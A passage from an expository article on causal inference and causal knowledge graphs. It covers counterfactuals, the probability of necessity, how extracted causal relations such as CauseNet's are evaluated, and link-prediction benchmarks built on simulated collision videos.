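| Chance that Y = 1 after do(X = 1) | 1/2 | 1/2 |
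| X was 1 and Y was 1. What would Y have been with X = 0? | 1 | 0 |
| X was 0 and Y was 0. What would Y have been with X = 1? | 0 | 1 |

The two models give the same predictions for every observation and every intervention, but different answers whenever the question is what Y would have been with the other value of X. A randomised experiment of any size would find an average effect of zero in both.

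Wang and colleagues repeat an example with this structure. Someone offers you $10,000 for correctly predicting a coin flip, and you guess heads and lose. Guessing tails has no advantage as a policy, so the intervention has zero effect. But given that you guessed heads and lost, guessing tails would have won you $10,000. People are confident about this counterfactual because they know how the bet works, which amounts to having the equation.

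In *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) prove the causal hierarchy theorem, which states that for almost every structural causal model, the facts at one level of Pearl's hierarchy do not determine all the facts at a higher level. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) explains that "almost every" means the exceptions have measure zero, so a model drawn at random from a continuous distribution of models has zero probability of being one. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) notes one exception, a model with no randomness, where the results of interventions determine the counterfactuals because every case behaves in the same way.

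*The Causal Description Gap* shows that even in simple models with only yes-or-no variables, the number of extra bits needed to specify the higher-level answers can grow with the square of the number of variables. The number of possible arrows grows at the same rate, so a large graph may need much causal knowledge that no amount of observation would supply.

The theorem concerns data without added assumptions, so causal inference is still possible when suitable assumptions are added. A correct causal graph is one such assumption, and if all the relevant variables are measured, it is enough to compute the effects of interventions from observational data. Counterfactuals require equations that neither a causal Bayesian network nor a knowledge graph copied from it supplies. The robot program of Love and colleagues can take these equations from the behaviour tree, but nobody has a comparable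 source for a human driver on an icy road.

The natural direct and indirect effects are also counterfactual quantities, although they look like ordinary averages. The direct effect depends on a driver's collision risk while distracted, combined with whatever lane change the same driver would have made while attentive. As Pearl explains, a standard experiment cannot measure this because it would have to test the same people in both states. Researchers can still identify the effects if they assume that, among drivers with the same measured characteristics, whether a driver would change lanes while attentive is independent of whether that driver would crash while distracted. They must also be able to identify the effect of distraction on lane changes and the joint effect of distraction and lane changes on collisions. A structural causal model meets these conditions if it has no cycles, its unobserved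 terms are independent and all its variables are measured.

A causal Bayesian network does not include the independence assumption. Without it, the probabilities in the distraction example are compatible with any direct effect from −0.014 to 0.106, even if every intervention on distraction and lane changes gives the same results. The effect is 0.106 when everyone who would change lanes while attentive would crash if they changed lanes while distracted, and −0.014 when none of them would. The independence assumption narrows this range to the single value 0.024.

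Statisticians disagree about how freely to make this assumption. In *Causal inference with a graphical hierarchy of interventions*, Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen separate the effects that can be identified under Pearl's model with independent error terms from those that need only James Robins's weaker model. *Direct and Indirect Effects of Sequential Treatments* (2012) adds that a natural direct effect has empirical meaning only if someone can explain how to carry out the intervention it describes. The lane-keeping system meets this condition, but many mediators in a general-purpose graph would not.

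### What added assumptions buy

Some counterfactuals can be computed without the full structural equations. The short note *3 layer causal hierarchy* allows for them when researchers have the equations "or properties of such models", and recent work shows that one such property, additive noise, can be very useful. In an additive-noise model, each variable is a function of its direct causes plus an unobserved term, so the unobserved factors that make one patient healthier than average add the same amount to that patient's health at every dose of a drug.

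*Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (De Lara, 2025) shows how strong this assumption is. In an imaginary randomised trial, raising the dose from 4 to 6 improves health by about 1.9 points on average. Alice took a dose of 4 and scored 5, which is below average for that dose. In a model with additive noise, she keeps her rank among the patients and would have scored about 6.9 at the higher dose. De Lara then builds a second model in which the unobserved term changes sign when the dose goes above 5, so patients who do badly at the low dose do well at the high one. In this model, Alice would have scored about 12.6 at the higher dose. Both models give the same distribution of outcomes at every dose, so the trial cannot distinguish between them.

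De Lara concludes that analysts should separate the two kinds of assumption. In a "canonical representation", they first fit the facts about interventions and then choose how each individual's outcomes under different interventions are related. Changing this choice doesn't affect the facts about interventions. Experiments can test many of those facts, but the choice usually can't be tested. A causal knowledge graph could store the choice as a labelled assumption, and its explanations could then include the caveat that Alice's 6.9 depends on the assumption that she keeps her rank.

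Han, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove in *CAFE* that if noise is additive and all the variables are measured, their joint distribution and the causal graph together determine a single answer to every individual counterfactual, given some technical conditions. When the graph is unknown, several graphs may fit the same data and imply different answers for the same person. Han and colleagues therefore trained a neural network to average over the plausible graphs and return a spread of answers when those graphs imply different ones.

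The method was tested on seven artificial datasets with additive noise, where the true counterfactuals are available. It had the lowest average error of the eight methods on six of them, but the improvement varied widely. On a dataset with many possible confounders, its error was 0.15, compared with 0.74 for assuming that the outcome would not have changed. On one of the two datasets named after Simpson's paradox, in which a trend reverses once a confounder is taken into account, it was 1.20 compared with 1.37.

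Additive noise does not suit the collision graph, because its variables are yes-or-no. A collision either happens or doesn't, so adding noise must always give a value of 0 or 1. If distraction has any effect, only a model without randomness can meet this condition. Graphs of events therefore need a different assumption, such as monotonicity, which means that the cause never prevents the effect in anyone.

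Stumpf and Quinzan also learn to predict counterfactuals without a known graph. When the answer is not identifiable, their method aims for an average over the models that fit the data. They train it on pairs of actual and counterfactual outcomes, which only a simulator can supply. They use backtracking counterfactuals, which differ from Pearl's, and an explanation that starts "if the driver had not been on the phone" could mean either kind. Pearl's version changes the driver's phone use and leaves the past the same. The backtracking version keeps all the equations and changes earlier circumstances to ones that would have led the driver not to use the phone, such as a less stressful day at work, which might also have changed how the driver drove.

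### Was it the phone?

Jaimini and Sheth's question "Was the collision due to phone usage or the slippery roads?" is about one crash. A natural way to make it precise is the probability of necessity, which Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, a paper that first appeared in 2000, define as the probability that the outcome would not have occurred without the cause, given that both did occur. For distraction and collisions, that is:

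```
PN = P(no collision if D had been 0 | D = 1, C = 1)
```

Tian and Pearl show that if the cause is unconfounded, PN lies between two bounds:

```
lower bound = max(0, P(C=1 | D=1) − P(C=1 | D=0)) / P(C=1 | D=1)
upper bound = min(P(C=1 | D=1), P(C=0 | D=0)) / P(C=1 | D=1)
```

In the distraction example, the chance of a collision is 0.092 for distracted drivers and 0.014 for attentive ones. The lower bound on PN is therefore 0.078 / 0.092 = 0.848, and the upper bound is 1. If distraction never prevents a collision, PN is exactly 0.848. But a distracted driver might drive very slowly and so avoid a crash that would have happened at normal speed. If there are such drivers, PN is higher than 0.848.

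For a distracted driver who crashed, the probability that distraction was responsible (PN) is at least 85%. A graph that stored only the total effect, 0.078, could easily mislead someone investigating the crash into thinking this probability was about 8%. The total effect is much smaller because it is an average over all drivers, most of whom would not crash whether distracted or not.

Further facts about the crash change the answer again. Assume that the unobserved terms are independent, that distraction never prevents a lane change, and that neither distraction nor a lane change ever prevents a collision. PN is then 0.9 for a distracted driver who crashed after a sudden lane change but only 0.5 for one who crashed without changing lanes, although the stored total effect is the same for both. *Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"* (Kuroki, 2012) similarly uses measured characteristics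 of study participants to narrow the bounds.

Even a good experiment can be misleading about a single case. Tian and Pearl describe a hypothetical lawsuit over the death of Mr. A, who chose to take a drug. In a randomised experiment, 16 of every 1,000 patients given the drug die, compared with 14 of every 1,000 without it. Applying the formula for PN to these rates alone suggests a probability of 0.125 that the drug was responsible. But among 2,000 patients who choose for themselves, 2 of the 1,000 who take the drug die, compared with 28 of the 1,000 who don't.

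Based on the experiment, 28 of these 2,000 patients would have died if nobody had taken the drug. Those 28 are the non-users who died, so both users who died, including Mr. A, would have lived without the drug, and PN is 1. Tian and Pearl admit that the numbers are contrived, but the example shows that how people come to be exposed to a cause can matter as much as its average effect. When the cause may be confounded and may prevent the outcome in some people, only combining experimental and observational data can narrow PN.

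The probability of necessity (PN) also fails when two causes are each sufficient to produce the outcome. Suppose a driver was on the phone and the road was icy, and either alone would have caused the crash. The crash would still have happened without one of them, so PN is zero for both, although it would be absurd to conclude that neither contributed to the crash.

Theories of actual causation try to handle such cases by looking at how the event unfolded. Suppose the driver, looking at the phone, hits another car just before reaching a patch of ice on which they would have crashed anyway. The phone was not necessary for a crash. But if we hold fixed the fact that the driver never reached the ice, the crash depends on the phone, so the phone counts as a cause. Tian and Pearl accept that PN is too crude when several stages lie between cause and effect, and point to work by Joseph Halpern and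 Pearl on definitions that take the stages into account. A graph that stores only general relations between types of event lacks the details needed for this kind of analysis, such as where the car was when it crashed.

### What an edge leaves out

An edge such as (distraction, causes, collision) provides only a small part of what these calculations need, even with a weight attached, because a single number cannot describe the form of the relation. In the distraction example, the effect of distraction on collisions is 0.01 for drivers who stay in lane and 0.15 for drivers who change lanes. A graph needs at least two numbers to record this, each stored with its condition.

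In a causal network, a missing arrow means that one variable does not directly affect another, and the truncated factorisation relies on this. On the web, people usually treat a missing triple as unknown, since nobody can enter every fact. A program that applies causal formulas to an incomplete knowledge graph therefore assumes there is no direct effect wherever an edge is missing. It also assumes there is no confounder when the graph omits one, such as the weather in the ice-cream graph.

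A cause may also be too vaguely defined to intervene on. Wang and colleagues give obesity as a classic example of an ill-defined treatment, because lowering someone's weight by diet and by surgery could affect their heart differently. Similarly, a phone call and a crying child may distract a driver in ways that lead to different mistakes, so do(distraction = 1) has no single result. Most standard methods also assume that what happens to one person doesn't depend on how others are treated, which is a poor assumption for traffic, where a distracted driver can cause a collision for an attentive driver in the next lane.

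Builders of a knowledge graph can easily create cycles by adding true statements one at a time. For example, collisions cause congestion, bored drivers in congestion look at their phones, and phone use causes collisions. Each triple is reasonable, but together they form a loop, and the factorisation does not apply to loops. The usual remedy is to give each variable a time, so that a collision at 8:00 causes congestion at 8:30. The edge would then have to record both times.

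An effect size also depends on the population in which it was measured. Suppose the collision risks stay the same, but the graph's users move to a city with dense traffic, where attentive drivers change lanes suddenly on 30% of trips instead of 10%. The direct effect of distraction rises from 0.024 to 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.15 = 0.052. Someone with the tables can correct the effect by replacing one number, but someone with only the stored effect would keep using 0.024 and could not tell that it was now less than half the true value.

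## Measurements of whether the stored relations are right

In the ice-cream example, one false arrow and one missing confounder made closing the stands look like a way to prevent drownings. A real causal knowledge graph can contain millions of arrows, taken from text, people, data or language models. Researchers usually check the arrows against their sources because that is much easier than checking them against the world, but a domain explanation needs arrows that have been checked against the world.

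### Relations extracted from text

*CauseNet* (Heindorf, Scholten and colleagues, 2020) extracted over 11 million causal relations from Wikipedia and a 2012 crawl of 733 million English web pages. The extraction started with eight well-known cause-effect pairs, such as smoking and cancer or earthquake and tsunami. A program searched Wikipedia for sentences containing both members of a pair and recorded the grammatical pattern that joined them, such as a cause that "leads to" an effect. It used these patterns to find new pairs, and the best-supported new pairs to find more patterns. After two rounds it had 53 patterns, which Heindorf and colleagues applied to the whole crawl. Each match became a triple with the relation "mayCause".

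Some of the patterns do not express causation. Two of the ten most productive use the words "associated with" and matched about 893,000 and 693,000 relations. One of them turns "smoking is associated with cancer" into an arrow from smoking to cancer. It would also turn "cancer is associated with smoking" into an arrow from cancer to smoking, although both sentences report the same correlation.

Heindorf and colleagues estimate the graph's precision at 83%, meaning the share of relations that the program extracted correctly. The reviewer compared each relation with one to three of its source sentences and judged whether they made that claim, not whether the claim was true. Heindorf and colleagues acknowledge that the graph contains the false claims that vaccination causes autism and that homosexuality causes HIV. Both would count as correct if the program had extracted them accurately from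 the source sentences. An explanation based on either edge would describe what some people on the web believed, not the world or a model.

The 83% figure may be too high even as a measure of extraction. It comes from a sample of 100 relations, with a margin of error of about seven percentage points either way. Heindorf and colleagues also sampled relations separately by source. Relations that came from web pages and matched only one pattern make up 92% of the graph, and their precision was 74%. Weighting each sample's precision by the size of its group gives about 75% for the whole graph.

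A smaller version of CauseNet keeps only relations found by at least two patterns. Its precision is 96%, but it has only 197,806 relations, less than 2% of the full graph. The filter removes many relations that come from misread sentences, because a program is unlikely to misread two different phrasings in the same way. It does not protect against popular falsehoods, which people phrase in many ways.

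The program skips sentences with common negations such as "not", but sentences can express doubt in other ways. Heindorf and colleagues give the example of a sentence about a film featuring scientists who are sceptical that human activity causes global warming. A pattern can extract the causal claim from that sentence and miss the scepticism.

CauseNet also mixes direct and indirect causes. Heindorf and colleagues note that stress might lead to cancer only by making people smoke more, but a web page may just say that stress causes cancer. A program that treats that edge as direct will wrongly predict that some of the effect of stress would remain if stressed people stopped smoking.

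To test whether CauseNet could answer real questions, Heindorf and colleagues took 2,169 questions of the form "can A cause B" from Bing's search logs. Crowd workers had already answered them after reading passages from the web. The correct answer was yes for 1,829 questions and no for 340. Looking up each pair in CauseNet gave a yes for 487 of the questions whose correct answer was yes (27%) and for 53 of those whose correct answer was no (16%).

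When the lookup answered yes, it was right 90% of the time, but answering yes to every question would have been right 84% of the time. The crowd workers' answers also came from web text, so a false belief that is common on the web could appear in both the graph and the answer key.

### Graphs of events

Unlike CauseNet, Wikidata (the structured database that accompanies Wikipedia) has entities for both particular events and types of event. *Building a Knowledge Graph of Events and Consequences Using Wikidata* (Hassanzadeh, 2021) uses Wikidata's existing causal relations to connect types of event that appear in the news. If one coup led to a conflict, for example, the graph can list "conflict" as a consequence of "coup d'état". The resulting graph has 50 types of event with 427 consequences and 563 examples, an average of 1.3 examples per consequence. A single example can show that a consequence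 is possible, but not how often it occurs.

Hassanzadeh then tried to fill gaps from Wikipedia. One neural network searched the text for answers to questions such as "What could X cause?", and a second matched each answer to a Wikidata entity. For coups, the system extracted six consequences, four of which were new. Hassanzadeh judged the overall quality to be high but gave no accuracy score, and named reversed edges as a major problem. The first network often returned a cause when asked for an effect.

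Some true relations could not enter the graph. Wikipedia stated that the COVID-19 pandemic had temporarily reduced emissions of pollutants and greenhouse gases, but Wikidata had no entity for such a reduction. An extraction program must then either drop the relation or link the pandemic to a less accurate entity, such as emissions in general.

*WikiCausal* (Hassanzadeh, 2024) provides a standard way to score causal knowledge graphs extracted from the same 68,391 Wikipedia articles. Recall is the share of Wikidata's existing causal relations that a program recovers. Precision is the share of extracted relations that a language model accepts when asked whether the cause could result in the effect. This is a weak test because almost any disaster could result in almost any other. Hassanzadeh chose the model and its settings by checking its answers against the relations already in Wikidata. Those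 relations are all meant to be true, so this check alone cannot show whether the model also accepts false ones.

### Relations from experts and volunteers

An expert can use knowledge of mechanisms and experiments that a sentence on the web leaves out. Heindorf and colleagues accept that a graph of causal knowledge, rather than causal claims, would need experts from every domain it covers. They think the huge size of this task may explain why so few causal knowledge bases exist.

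Heindorf and colleagues counted the causal relations in two knowledge bases that volunteers helped build. They found 21,485 in the English part of ConceptNet and 95,335 in Wikidata. Over 80% of the Wikidata relations gave the cause of a particular person's death rather than a general causal relation.

In the test with Bing questions, ConceptNet produced a yes for one of the 1,829 questions whose answer was yes. Wikidata did so for ten of the 1,108 such questions that the researchers could match to its entities. ConceptNet's poor result may be partly due to the matching, which required the exact wording. These figures measure coverage, not how many of the volunteers' relations are true.

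For the CausalKG experiments in *Influence of Backdoor Paths on Causal Link Prediction*, Jaimini, Henson and Sheth (2024) filtered the human-rated relations to produce the graphs. They first deleted every relation with the lowest rating. They then deleted edges that created loops and discarded graphs that had become too small, which left 764 graphs.

A loop among events in a single video must contain a wrong edge, because a later collision cannot cause an earlier one. But deleting an edge to break the loop may not remove the wrong one. Because the videos are simulated, a better check is possible in principle: a researcher could remove one object, rerun the simulation and see whether the second collision still happens.

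### Relations discovered in data

Causal discovery programs look for arrows in measurements, mainly by testing which variables are independent of each other once others are held fixed. Suppose records show that rain and skidding are correlated, but that the correlation disappears among roads that are equally wet. Three arrangements fit these records:

```
rain      →  wet road  →  skidding
skidding  →  wet road  →  rain
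rain      ←  wet road  →  skidding
```

The records rule out a fourth arrangement, in which rain and skidding are independent causes of a wet road, because the two would then be uncorrelated overall. Anyone can rule out the second and third arrangements, but only with knowledge about the weather that isn't in the records. A program that relies on independence tests can therefore find many of the connections but only some of their directions, even with unlimited data and no unmeasured confounders.

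Zhao, Wang and colleagues, in *Neuro-Symbolic Causal Boosting*, combine such tests with a language model to explain changes in a financial company's telephone sales. They used 121,635 records from March to June 2025. The program starts with the outcome and looks for its direct causes, then for the causes of those. It keeps a connection between two variables if they remain related whichever set of up to three other variables it holds fixed.

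Limiting each set to three variables keeps the search manageable and suits small samples. But if one variable affected another through four separate mediators, no set of three would block all four routes, and the program would store an indirect link as a direct one.

For each connection, the program prompts the language model to choose the more plausible direction from the variables' names and descriptions. It accepts the answer if the model's consistency score is high enough. Otherwise, it assumes additive noise, fits an equation in each direction and chooses the direction in which the leftover variation is independent of the proposed cause.

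Sales also depend on customer demand, which nobody had measured, so Zhao and colleagues used previous sales as a stand-in. They assumed that demand changes little over short periods. If demand changed suddenly, the program could wrongly attribute the resulting change in sales to the sales staff.

Zhao and colleagues report that their method reduced prediction error by 57.5% compared with correlation-based methods when conditions differed from those in training. This is some evidence for the graph, because correlations often fail when conditions change. The evidence is indirect, because the improvement could also come from the predictor's different type of network and order of fitting. A graph with a few reversed arrows might produce predictions that are almost as accurate but lead the manager to change the wrong things.

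### Relations proposed by language models

To score a proposed graph, researchers can compare its edges with a reference graph. Suppose the reference is the collision network, with these six edges:

```
phone use      → distraction
snow           → slippery road
rain           → slippery road
distraction    → lane change
slippery road  → lane change
lane change    → collision
```

A hypothetical language model proposes seven edges. Five are correct, one is reversed (lane change → distraction) and one is an indirect link (phone use → collision). Its precision is 5/7, or 71%, and its recall is 5/6, or 83%.

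These scores don't show the combined effect of the two mistakes. The reversed edge cuts the route from phone use to collisions through lane changes, and the extra edge replaces it with a direct one. The graph would still correctly answer that phone use causes collisions, so checking it only on simple yes-or-no questions like this would miss the problem. But it would wrongly imply that preventing sudden lane changes wouldn't make phone use less dangerous.

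A common objection to edges from language models is that the models repeat causal statements from their training data. If a model was trained on thousands of sentences about smoking and cancer, its correct answer about them is not evidence that it can work out a new relation. Its edges would then have the same main weakness as CauseNet's, and unlike with CauseNet, the builder would not have the original sentence to check.

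Hassanzadeh's scoring method depends on this kind of repetition. He expects language models to judge the extracted relations well because they have probably been trained on Wikipedia and Wikidata. But the model and the graph may then share a source, so if a Wikipedia article contains a mistake, the program can extract it and the model can score it as correct. Hassanzadeh does not use the models for extraction, because he wants methods that also work on private documents, such as a company's internal reports, which are less likely to be in the models' training data.

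The objection to repetition matters less for a graph that only has to organise what people already know. Someone building a graph of road safety wants the textbook relations, and a language model can supply them faster than a panel of experts. The objection is much stronger for a new drug or an unusual factory fault, where there may be no reliable text to repeat.

Another approach, used by Zhao and colleagues, is to limit the language model to choosing the direction of each connection, for which common sense about what happens first is often enough. The data determine which variables are connected. But the statistical test of direction runs only when the model's confidence is low, so a confident error about direction goes uncorrected even if the data contain evidence against it.

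Language models can also give different answers to the same causal question, so some researchers add relevant parts of an existing knowledge graph to the prompt. This may make the answers more consistent and accurate, but it also makes them less useful for checking that graph, because the model may repeat a false edge from the prompt.

### Estimating effects over a knowledge graph

A knowledge graph can also provide the data for measuring an effect. The graph then needs different content from CauseNet's, such as records of papers, their authors and their review scores. Its rules also matter, because they imply facts that nobody entered.

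*Causal Relationship over Knowledge Graphs* (Huang, 2022) introduced CareKG, a formal language for asking causal questions about the classes and relations in a graph. It accounts for rules such as how many values a relation may have and which classes contain others. For example, if every novelist is a writer, a question about writers should include people whom the graph lists only as novelists. Huang tested on an artificial graph whether CareKG could express and measure relations that depend on such rules. Initial results suggested that it could handle some that earlier methods missed.

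In *CauseKG*, Huang and Vidal (2024) examine how much the rules change an estimate. They ask whether prestigious authors get better review scores, and count a paper as "high prestige" if its authors' average prestige is above 50. One paper in their example has two authors, Eva with a prestige of 10 and Bob with 80, so its average is 45 and it belongs in the low-prestige group.

The database, however, lists Bob twice under different identifiers and lists Eva only as the person who submitted the paper, not as an author. A program that uses these records uncorrected calculates an average of (80 + 80) / 2 = 80 and puts the paper in the high-prestige group. Two rules correct the mistake. An email address belongs to only one author, so the two entries for Bob, which share an address, refer to the same person. Whoever submits a paper is one of its authors, so Eva counts too. In the example, the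 uncorrected records give an effect of 0.38 when the true effect is zero.

CauseKG applies the rules to the relevant part of the graph, merges duplicate entities and builds a table with one row per paper. Each row has the paper's treatment (high or low prestige), its outcome (the review score) and the values of any confounders, such as the authors' citations. The program then estimates the effect by backdoor adjustment, using machine-learning models instead of the sums. The rules can correct the data only for confounders the user names, and they cannot detect one the user forgot.

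Huang and Vidal first tested the method on 15 artificial datasets, each with 10,000 authors and 75,000 papers. They set the true effects themselves. For example, an author's own prestige raised the score by 1 when reviewers could see the names and had no effect when they couldn't. They then gave extra identifiers to 0%, 25%, 50% or 75% of the high-prestige authors in each dataset, which made 60 versions.

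As the share of duplicated authors grew, CauseKG's error stayed about the same, while the error of CaRL, an earlier system for relational databases, rose between 25% and 75% duplication. But CauseKG was already more accurate for most of the effects without duplicates, because it used a better estimation method for unequal groups. The growth in the gap between their errors is therefore better evidence for the value of CauseKG's rules than the total gap. Running CauseKG with its rules switched off would have separated the effect of the rules from that of the estimation method.

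The test also suited the rule, because every duplicate had the same email address as the original. With real authors, the rule would miss duplicates when someone changes jobs and gets a new address, and it would merge different people in a research group that shares one.

Huang and Vidal then put six questions to real data on papers, writers and hospital patients:

| Effect | CaRL, without the rules | CauseKG, with the rules |
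|---|---|---|
| Author prestige on acceptance, names visible | 7.5 points higher | 6.5 points higher |
| Author prestige on acceptance, names hidden | 1.1 points higher | 0.3 points higher |
| Attending a top-100 university on a writer's first book | 39.6 months later | 27.0 months later |
| Writing science fiction on a writer's first book | 15.7 months earlier | 11.7 months later |
| Lack of insurance on length of hospital stay | 35.4 hours shorter | 43.4 hours shorter |
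| Lack of insurance on deaths | 6.4 points higher | 4.1 points higher |

The result for science fiction changes sign. The underlying graph uses several names for the same relation, such as two versions of "author". CaRL recognised only one name for each relation, so it left out many writers. CauseKG treated the names as equivalent and included those writers.

Nobody knows the true effects in these cases. Huang and Vidal show that the differences between the two systems are statistically significant, but not which system is right. For science fiction, they point to an earlier study that agrees with CauseKG. The tiny effect of prestige when reviewers can't see the names is also plausible. For the hospital questions, illness, age and wealth could all affect both insurance and survival, so 4.1 points may not be the number of deaths that insurance would prevent.

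Hoehndorf (2025) proposes a framework that marks which types of relation in a graph are causal, adds probabilities to the nodes and selects confounders automatically from the graph's structure. Its application is drug side effects. Automatic selection would leave less to the user and could catch a confounder that the user had overlooked, provided the graph contained it.

### Errors along a chain

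Explanations often join several edges. Take three invented ones: heavy rain causes a flooded underpass, a flooded underpass causes diverted traffic, and diverted traffic causes a late ambulance. If each edge is 80% likely to be correct and the errors are independent, the chance that all three are correct is:

```
0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512
```

An explanation that the rain delayed the ambulance would then rest on a fully correct chain only about half the time. With 96% accuracy per edge, the whole chain would be correct 88% of the time, and with 75% accuracy, 42% of the time.

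Errors in real graphs are seldom independent. If all three edges came from the same article, they might be right or wrong together, and the chance that all three are right could be as high as 80%. If no two edges were ever wrong together, that chance would be only 40%.

A chain can also fail when every edge is defensible. One of the best-supported three-edge chains in CauseNet runs from lightning to fire, from fire to damage, and from damage to cancer. Fire damages buildings, while the damage that leads to cancer is presumably to cells. CauseNet merges concepts whenever their text matches, so both kinds of damage share a node. These chains came from connecting web sources, and Heindorf and colleagues note that none of the chains appeared explicitly in any individual source.

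Even if every link in a chain is correct, the first cause may have very little effect on the last outcome. Suppose each cause in the ambulance example raises the chance of its effect by 30 percentage points, the rain affects the ambulance only through this chain, and there is no confounding. The rain then raises the chance of a late ambulance by 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027, or 2.7 percentage points.

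### What provenance and confidence scores can repair

For each relation it found in a sentence, CauseNet stores the sentence, the pattern that matched it and the web address. With these records, a builder can delete everything that came from an unreliable site, drop the "associated with" patterns, or show users the original sentence so they can judge it. If a journal retracts a study, the builder can find the edges that cite it.

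Provenance is less useful for counting support, because ten websites that make the same claim may all have copied it from one press release and should then count as one source. Huang and Vidal also warn that how often people write about a cause and its effect does not reflect the strength of the relation. For example, people write much more about plane crashes than about ordinary falls at home.

Hassanzadeh's event graph stores two confidence scores for each extracted relation, one for the answer found in the text and one for the match to a Wikidata entity. Neither is the probability that the relation is true, and both could be 0.99 for a false relation if the article is wrong. To estimate that probability from the scores, a researcher would have to check a sample of relations against experiments or other strong evidence and see how often those with each score were correct.

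Source sentences, web addresses and scores are attached only to edges already in the graph, so they can't show a user that an edge or a confounder is missing. Only about 9% of the relations that Heindorf and colleagues extracted from the text of Wikipedia articles also turned up in their web crawl, even though they used the same patterns on both. Each source evidently lacks most of what the other contains.

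## Benchmark experiments that predict missing causes

Link prediction is one way to deal with missing edges. In *CausalLP*, Jaimini and colleagues treat a missing cause as a missing edge in the graph, so they can use existing software to rank candidates for it. They ran three such experiments, all on simulated videos of colliding objects.

In one of these videos, a red cube enters from the left and collides with a yellow ball, the ball hits a blue cylinder, and the cylinder moves. The experiments include "causal explanation", which ranks the possible types of an event's cause, and "causal prediction", which ranks the possible types of its effect. When Jaimini and colleagues introduce causal explanation, they explain the collision between the cube and the ball by the event "the red cube enters from the left". In the experiment, however, the correct answer is only the event type "enter", without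 the object or the direction.

The standard methods can predict only direct links, but the type of a cause is two steps away from the effect. Jaimini and colleagues therefore add a shortcut relation, "causedByType":

```
ball hits cylinder        causedBy       cube collides with ball
cube collides with ball   is a           Collide
ball hits cylinder        causedByType   Collide
```

To test the program, they hide the answer in the third line and ask it to fill the gap in (ball hits cylinder, causedByType, ?).

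The first version of the paper, *CausalDisco* (Jaimini, Henson and Sheth, 2024), called this task causal discovery. In July 2024, Jaimini and colleagues changed the title and described the task as finding missing relations, but kept the same results. The new description is more accurate because the program learns only from a graph of events and links that people have already labelled, and never analyses how the objects move.

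### Ranking the answers to one query

TransE, one of the four embedding methods in *CausalLP*, treats the lists of numbers for entities and relations as positions and movements in space. It adds the relation's numbers to the event's numbers and looks for candidates near the result. Real embeddings use long lists, but two invented numbers are enough to show the calculation. If "ball hits cylinder" is at (2, 1) and "causedByType" is (1, 2), the answer should be near (3, 3):

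| Candidate | Position | Distance from (3, 3) | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collide | (3, 4) | 1 | 1 |
| Move | (5, 3) | 2 | 2 |
| Enter | (6, 7) | 5 | 3 |

The program learns the positions by comparing true triples with corrupted ones, in which it has replaced the first or last item, as in (ball hits cylinder, causedByType, Enter). It adjusts the numbers that make up the positions so that the true triples score better. The other three methods, DistMult, HolE and ComplEx, learn the same way but combine the numbers by forms of multiplication.

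The test also uses corrupted triples. The program leaves out any corrupted version of the hidden triple that is in the training or validation data, scores the rest along with the hidden triple, and records the hidden triple's rank. If three hidden triples come 1st, 2nd and 10th, the mean reciprocal rank (MRR) is (1 + 0.5 + 0.1) / 3 = 0.53. Jaimini and colleagues also report Hits@k, the share of hidden triples that rank in the top k.

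For comparison, a program that ranked only the dataset's 27 event types, in random order, would have an average MRR of about 0.14. Ranking the most common types first would do better, perhaps much better if a few types dominate. None of the three papers compares its results with this strategy.

Jaimini and colleagues also describe the ranking as covering both kinds of corrupted triple. If so, the MRR partly measures how well the program identifies the right event when given the type of its cause, whereas someone who wants an explanation starts with the event and looks for the cause.

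### The videos and the ratings

The videos and ratings come from *CLEVRER-Humans* (Mao, Yang and colleagues, 2023). Each video lasts about five seconds and shows up to five cubes, spheres and cylinders moving on a flat surface. Mao and colleagues first asked online workers to complete sentences such as "___ because the yellow cylinder collides with the purple square". This produced 1,724 descriptions of events in 100 videos. They then trained a neural network on these descriptions to describe events in the remaining videos.

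Workers then removed the incorrect descriptions and gave the responsibility ratings that *CausalLP* uses as weights. This produced a causal event graph for each video, with events as nodes and ratings on the arrows. The average rating was 1.70, because most pairs of events in a video have no causal connection.

Jaimini and colleagues started with 891 graphs and kept 764 after filtering. Mao and colleagues report 1,099 videos in their 2023 version, so the experiments may have used an earlier release. The two groups also use different thresholds for causation. Mao and colleagues count an arrow as causal if it is rated 4 or more, and participants in their study would have set the threshold at 3.6 on average. Jaimini and colleagues keep every arrow rated 2 or more, so they count even "a bit responsible" as causal.

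Because the videos are simulated, Mao and colleagues could compare people's judgements with a counterfactual test. For 50 videos, they removed the objects involved in an earlier event, except any also involved in the later one, and checked whether the later event still happened. (Their written definition counts the earlier event as a cause if the later one still happens, presumably by mistake.) Only 54% of the relations that people judged causal passed the test, and people judged only 61% of the relations that passed to be causal.

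The disagreement does not mean that people were wrong, since removing an object changes more than removing one event. In one example, people rejected an object's mere presence as the cause of a collision, probably because they saw another collision as the more direct cause. But the figures are a strong reason not to treat the ratings as measured effects of interventions. Mao and colleagues warn that their graphs generally differ from causal graphical models and may not obey the same rules of inference.

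A much cruder rule, which counts an earlier event as a cause of a later one if the two share an object, came closer to people's judgements. It picked out 96% of the relations that people judged causal, but people accepted only 62% of its selections. A program could therefore reproduce many of the human labels from the order of events and the objects involved, without any information about what would have happened otherwise.

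### Closing a leak between training and test

Link-prediction experiments usually put randomly chosen links in the training and test sets. In a causal graph, this can give away the answer. Suppose event G is a collision that makes a cylinder slide, and the sliding is event C. The test might hide the first of these links and leave the others in the training data:

```
G   causesType   Slide        (hidden)
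G   causes       C            (training)
C   causedBy     G            (training)
C   is a         Slide        (training)
```

The program can work out the hidden link by going from G to C and then to C's type. A high score would show that it can combine stored facts, but not that it can predict an unknown effect.

Jaimini and colleagues propose a "Markov-based split" to prevent this. They put 612 of the 764 graphs in the training set and cut each of the other 152 in two, one step below its starting event. For causal prediction, the program trains on the earlier part of each cut graph and is tested on the later part. For causal explanation, it trains on the later part and is tested on the earlier part. Links that cross the cut go into the test set, so the program can no longer go from G to C.

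The name comes from the local Markov property of causal networks, by which a variable is independent of its non-effects once its direct causes are known. Graphs of human ratings need not have this property, as Mao and colleagues' warning implies. The split is still sensible, because removing the links that reveal the answer makes the test fairer either way.

It is less clear how much the leak affected the scores. Jaimini and colleagues write that the random split gave higher scores, with and without weights, and attribute the difference to leakage. But they also report that the Markov-based split gave scores 0.75% higher for explanation with weights and 15.28% higher for prediction without weights. The two splits also test different sets of links, so even a consistent difference between their scores would not measure the effect of the leak alone.

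### Adding weights

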